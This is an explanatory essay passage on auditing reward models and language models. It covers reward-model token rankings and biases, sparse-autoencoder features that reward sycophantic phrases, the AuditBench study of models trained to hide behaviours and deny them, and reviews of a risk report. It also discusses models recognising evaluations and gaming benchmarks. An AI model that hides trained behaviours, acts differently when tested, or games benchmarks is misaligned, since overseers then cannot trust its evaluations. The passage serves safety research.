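Changing one feature works only if the tester suspects the right one. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided this guess by having ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary contained about 128,000 to 256,000 words, parts of words and symbols.

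Two reward models from the same developer ranked words very differently. One put "love" at the top and words for violence and abuse at the bottom, while the other put "freedom" at the top and mostly fragments of computer code at the bottom. Models built on the same underlying language model tended to rank words alike, and common words generally scored higher. Some of what a reward model rewards therefore seems to come from its original training on text rather than from raters.

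Both models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that these words appear disproportionately in the unsafe answers that raters reject. In a search for short phrases using one of the models, "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring answers to questions about both the greatest thing ever and the worst. If the scores reflected an opinion of the group, they should have been opposite for the two questions. Low scores for both suggest that the model penalised any mention of the group, which no developer is likely to have intended.

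The team also compared the reward models' rankings with those from a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and ideas. The average Kendall's tau between a reward model's ranking and the visitors' was 0.29, compared with 0.55 between two reward models. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.29 means that a reward model put about 65% of pairs in the same order as the visitors did. The visitors ranked "Black people" at about 200 out of about 7,500 items, while the reward models ranked it at 6,591 on average.

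These visitors were not representative, and they saw pictures and a slightly different question. Chatbots also don't usually give one-word answers. The search is better at finding suspicious patterns than at showing how much they affect ordinary answers.

Researchers can also look for the internal features behind a score. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 post, describes an attempt to do this with a reward model of about seven billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features that people can often interpret, most of them inactive at any moment. Researchers can remove a feature and score the text again to see how much that feature contributed to the score.

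The reward model gave a higher score to a correct answer about the capital of France if "Thank you. No problem!" followed it. It also gave higher scores to replies in which the assistant told the user "you're right", even when the assistant had been right. Web addresses lowered the score. In one case, removing the feature for "I don't know" raised the score from 4.79 to 6.02. But removing all the relevant features the researchers could find often did not explain the whole difference in score.

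A reader of the post found a likely reason the reward model penalizes web addresses. In the training data, 940 pairs had a web address only in the rejected answer and 199 had one only in the preferred answer. A rule predicting that raters reject the answer with a web address would be right for 83% of these pairs. Learning that rule would help the reward model predict raters' choices, even if raters had rejected those answers for other reasons, such as a made-up address.

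Another reader asked whether the method was any better than what developers already do, which is to read high-scoring answers, notice that many contain "thank you", and add the phrase to other answers to see how their scores change. The post's reply was that internal features can also reveal changes the tester made by accident, such as dropping a full stop while shortening an answer.

### Searching for concealed behaviour

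The policy itself is harder to examine if it has learned to hide something. To measure how well such examinations work, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users or opposing AI regulation. Half learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it and half from documents that described it. The team then trained all of them not to confess.

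An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, which counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and the table shows how it did with additional tools.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Unusual prompts, such as raw text for the model to continue | 34.5–35.0% |
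| Many such prompts at once, written by another model | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

One of the unusual prompts makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Marks and colleagues introduced this technique in 2025, and it can reveal things the model has learned to hide when it writes as the assistant.

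Sheshadri and colleagues found that access to the models' internal activity gave only limited help. With the less thorough training against confessing, tools that used this access raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents, but they made little difference on models that had learned from demonstrations. Even good evidence did not always help, because the agent sometimes failed to use a tool or to draw the right conclusion from its results.

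The agent usually found flattery and self-promotion by chatting alone, because these appear in ordinary answers. It found deference to users in only 17 of 64 attempts by chatting alone, but in 41 of 64 when it also had the automated tester's summaries, which covered longer conversations. For a hidden concern with animal welfare, the summaries reduced successes from 60 to 37. A developer would need several methods, since one can reveal behaviour that another misses.

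An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. If the best tool finds a hidden behaviour 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean audit would lower the probability of one from 50% to 30%, or 0.42 / (0.42 + 1). Real audits would be less conclusive, because the agent always made ten guesses and an auditor of an unknown model could not tell which, if any, was right. The hidden behaviours also came from deliberate training, and habits that a model picks up from raters' approval might be easier or harder to find.

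### Good behaviour with more than one explanation

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company didn't know about. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument relied partly on the company's assessment of how the models behave. The report also acknowledged that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

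METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than the success of alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

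METR did not conclude that the models were misaligned. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change. The reviewers' reason for reassurance is likely to weaken as models become more capable, so the same good behaviour would justify less confidence in a stronger model.

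More tests of the same sort may not help much. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. If a model would pass 99% of the time whether it had learned the preference or only how to game the test, a pass doesn't change the odds that it learned the preference.

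### When reliable behaviour is enough

For many uses, a developer can reasonably say that what the model learned doesn't matter as long as it behaves well. Similarly, one comment on the post about internal features suggests that because the strange scores came from artificial examples, the reward model might give more sensible scores to answers a chatbot would actually write.

Ordinary statistics support this reply. If a system fails on a share f of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. A developer who finds no failures in 3,000 cases can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000, whichever explanation of the good behaviour is true.

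Judging a system by its outputs on test cases works only if the test cases come from the same source as the cases the system will face, the judge can recognise a failure, and one failure in 1,000 is tolerable. A tool that drafts product descriptions can meet these conditions if an employee reads each draft before publishing it. The employee can correct a poor draft in a minute, and nobody needs to know whether the tool learned what makes a good description or only what the company's editors tend to approve.

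Medical advice is harder to test because untrained raters may not recognise a dangerous answer about ibuprofen, so 3,000 approvals from them would not mean 3,000 successes. Pharmacists could mark the answers instead, but a failure rate of one in 1,000 could still mean up to 1,000 dangerous replies from a service that answers a million such questions.

Further training can also make old test results irrelevant. The feeding robot's reward model was reliable on the examples the researchers had collected, but training then moved the spoon to places those examples rarely covered. A developer who keeps training a chatbot against the same reward model has to test again on the chatbot's new answers. If a model can tell a test from real use, its answers to even a large set of realistic questions are no longer a fair sample of what it will do after release.
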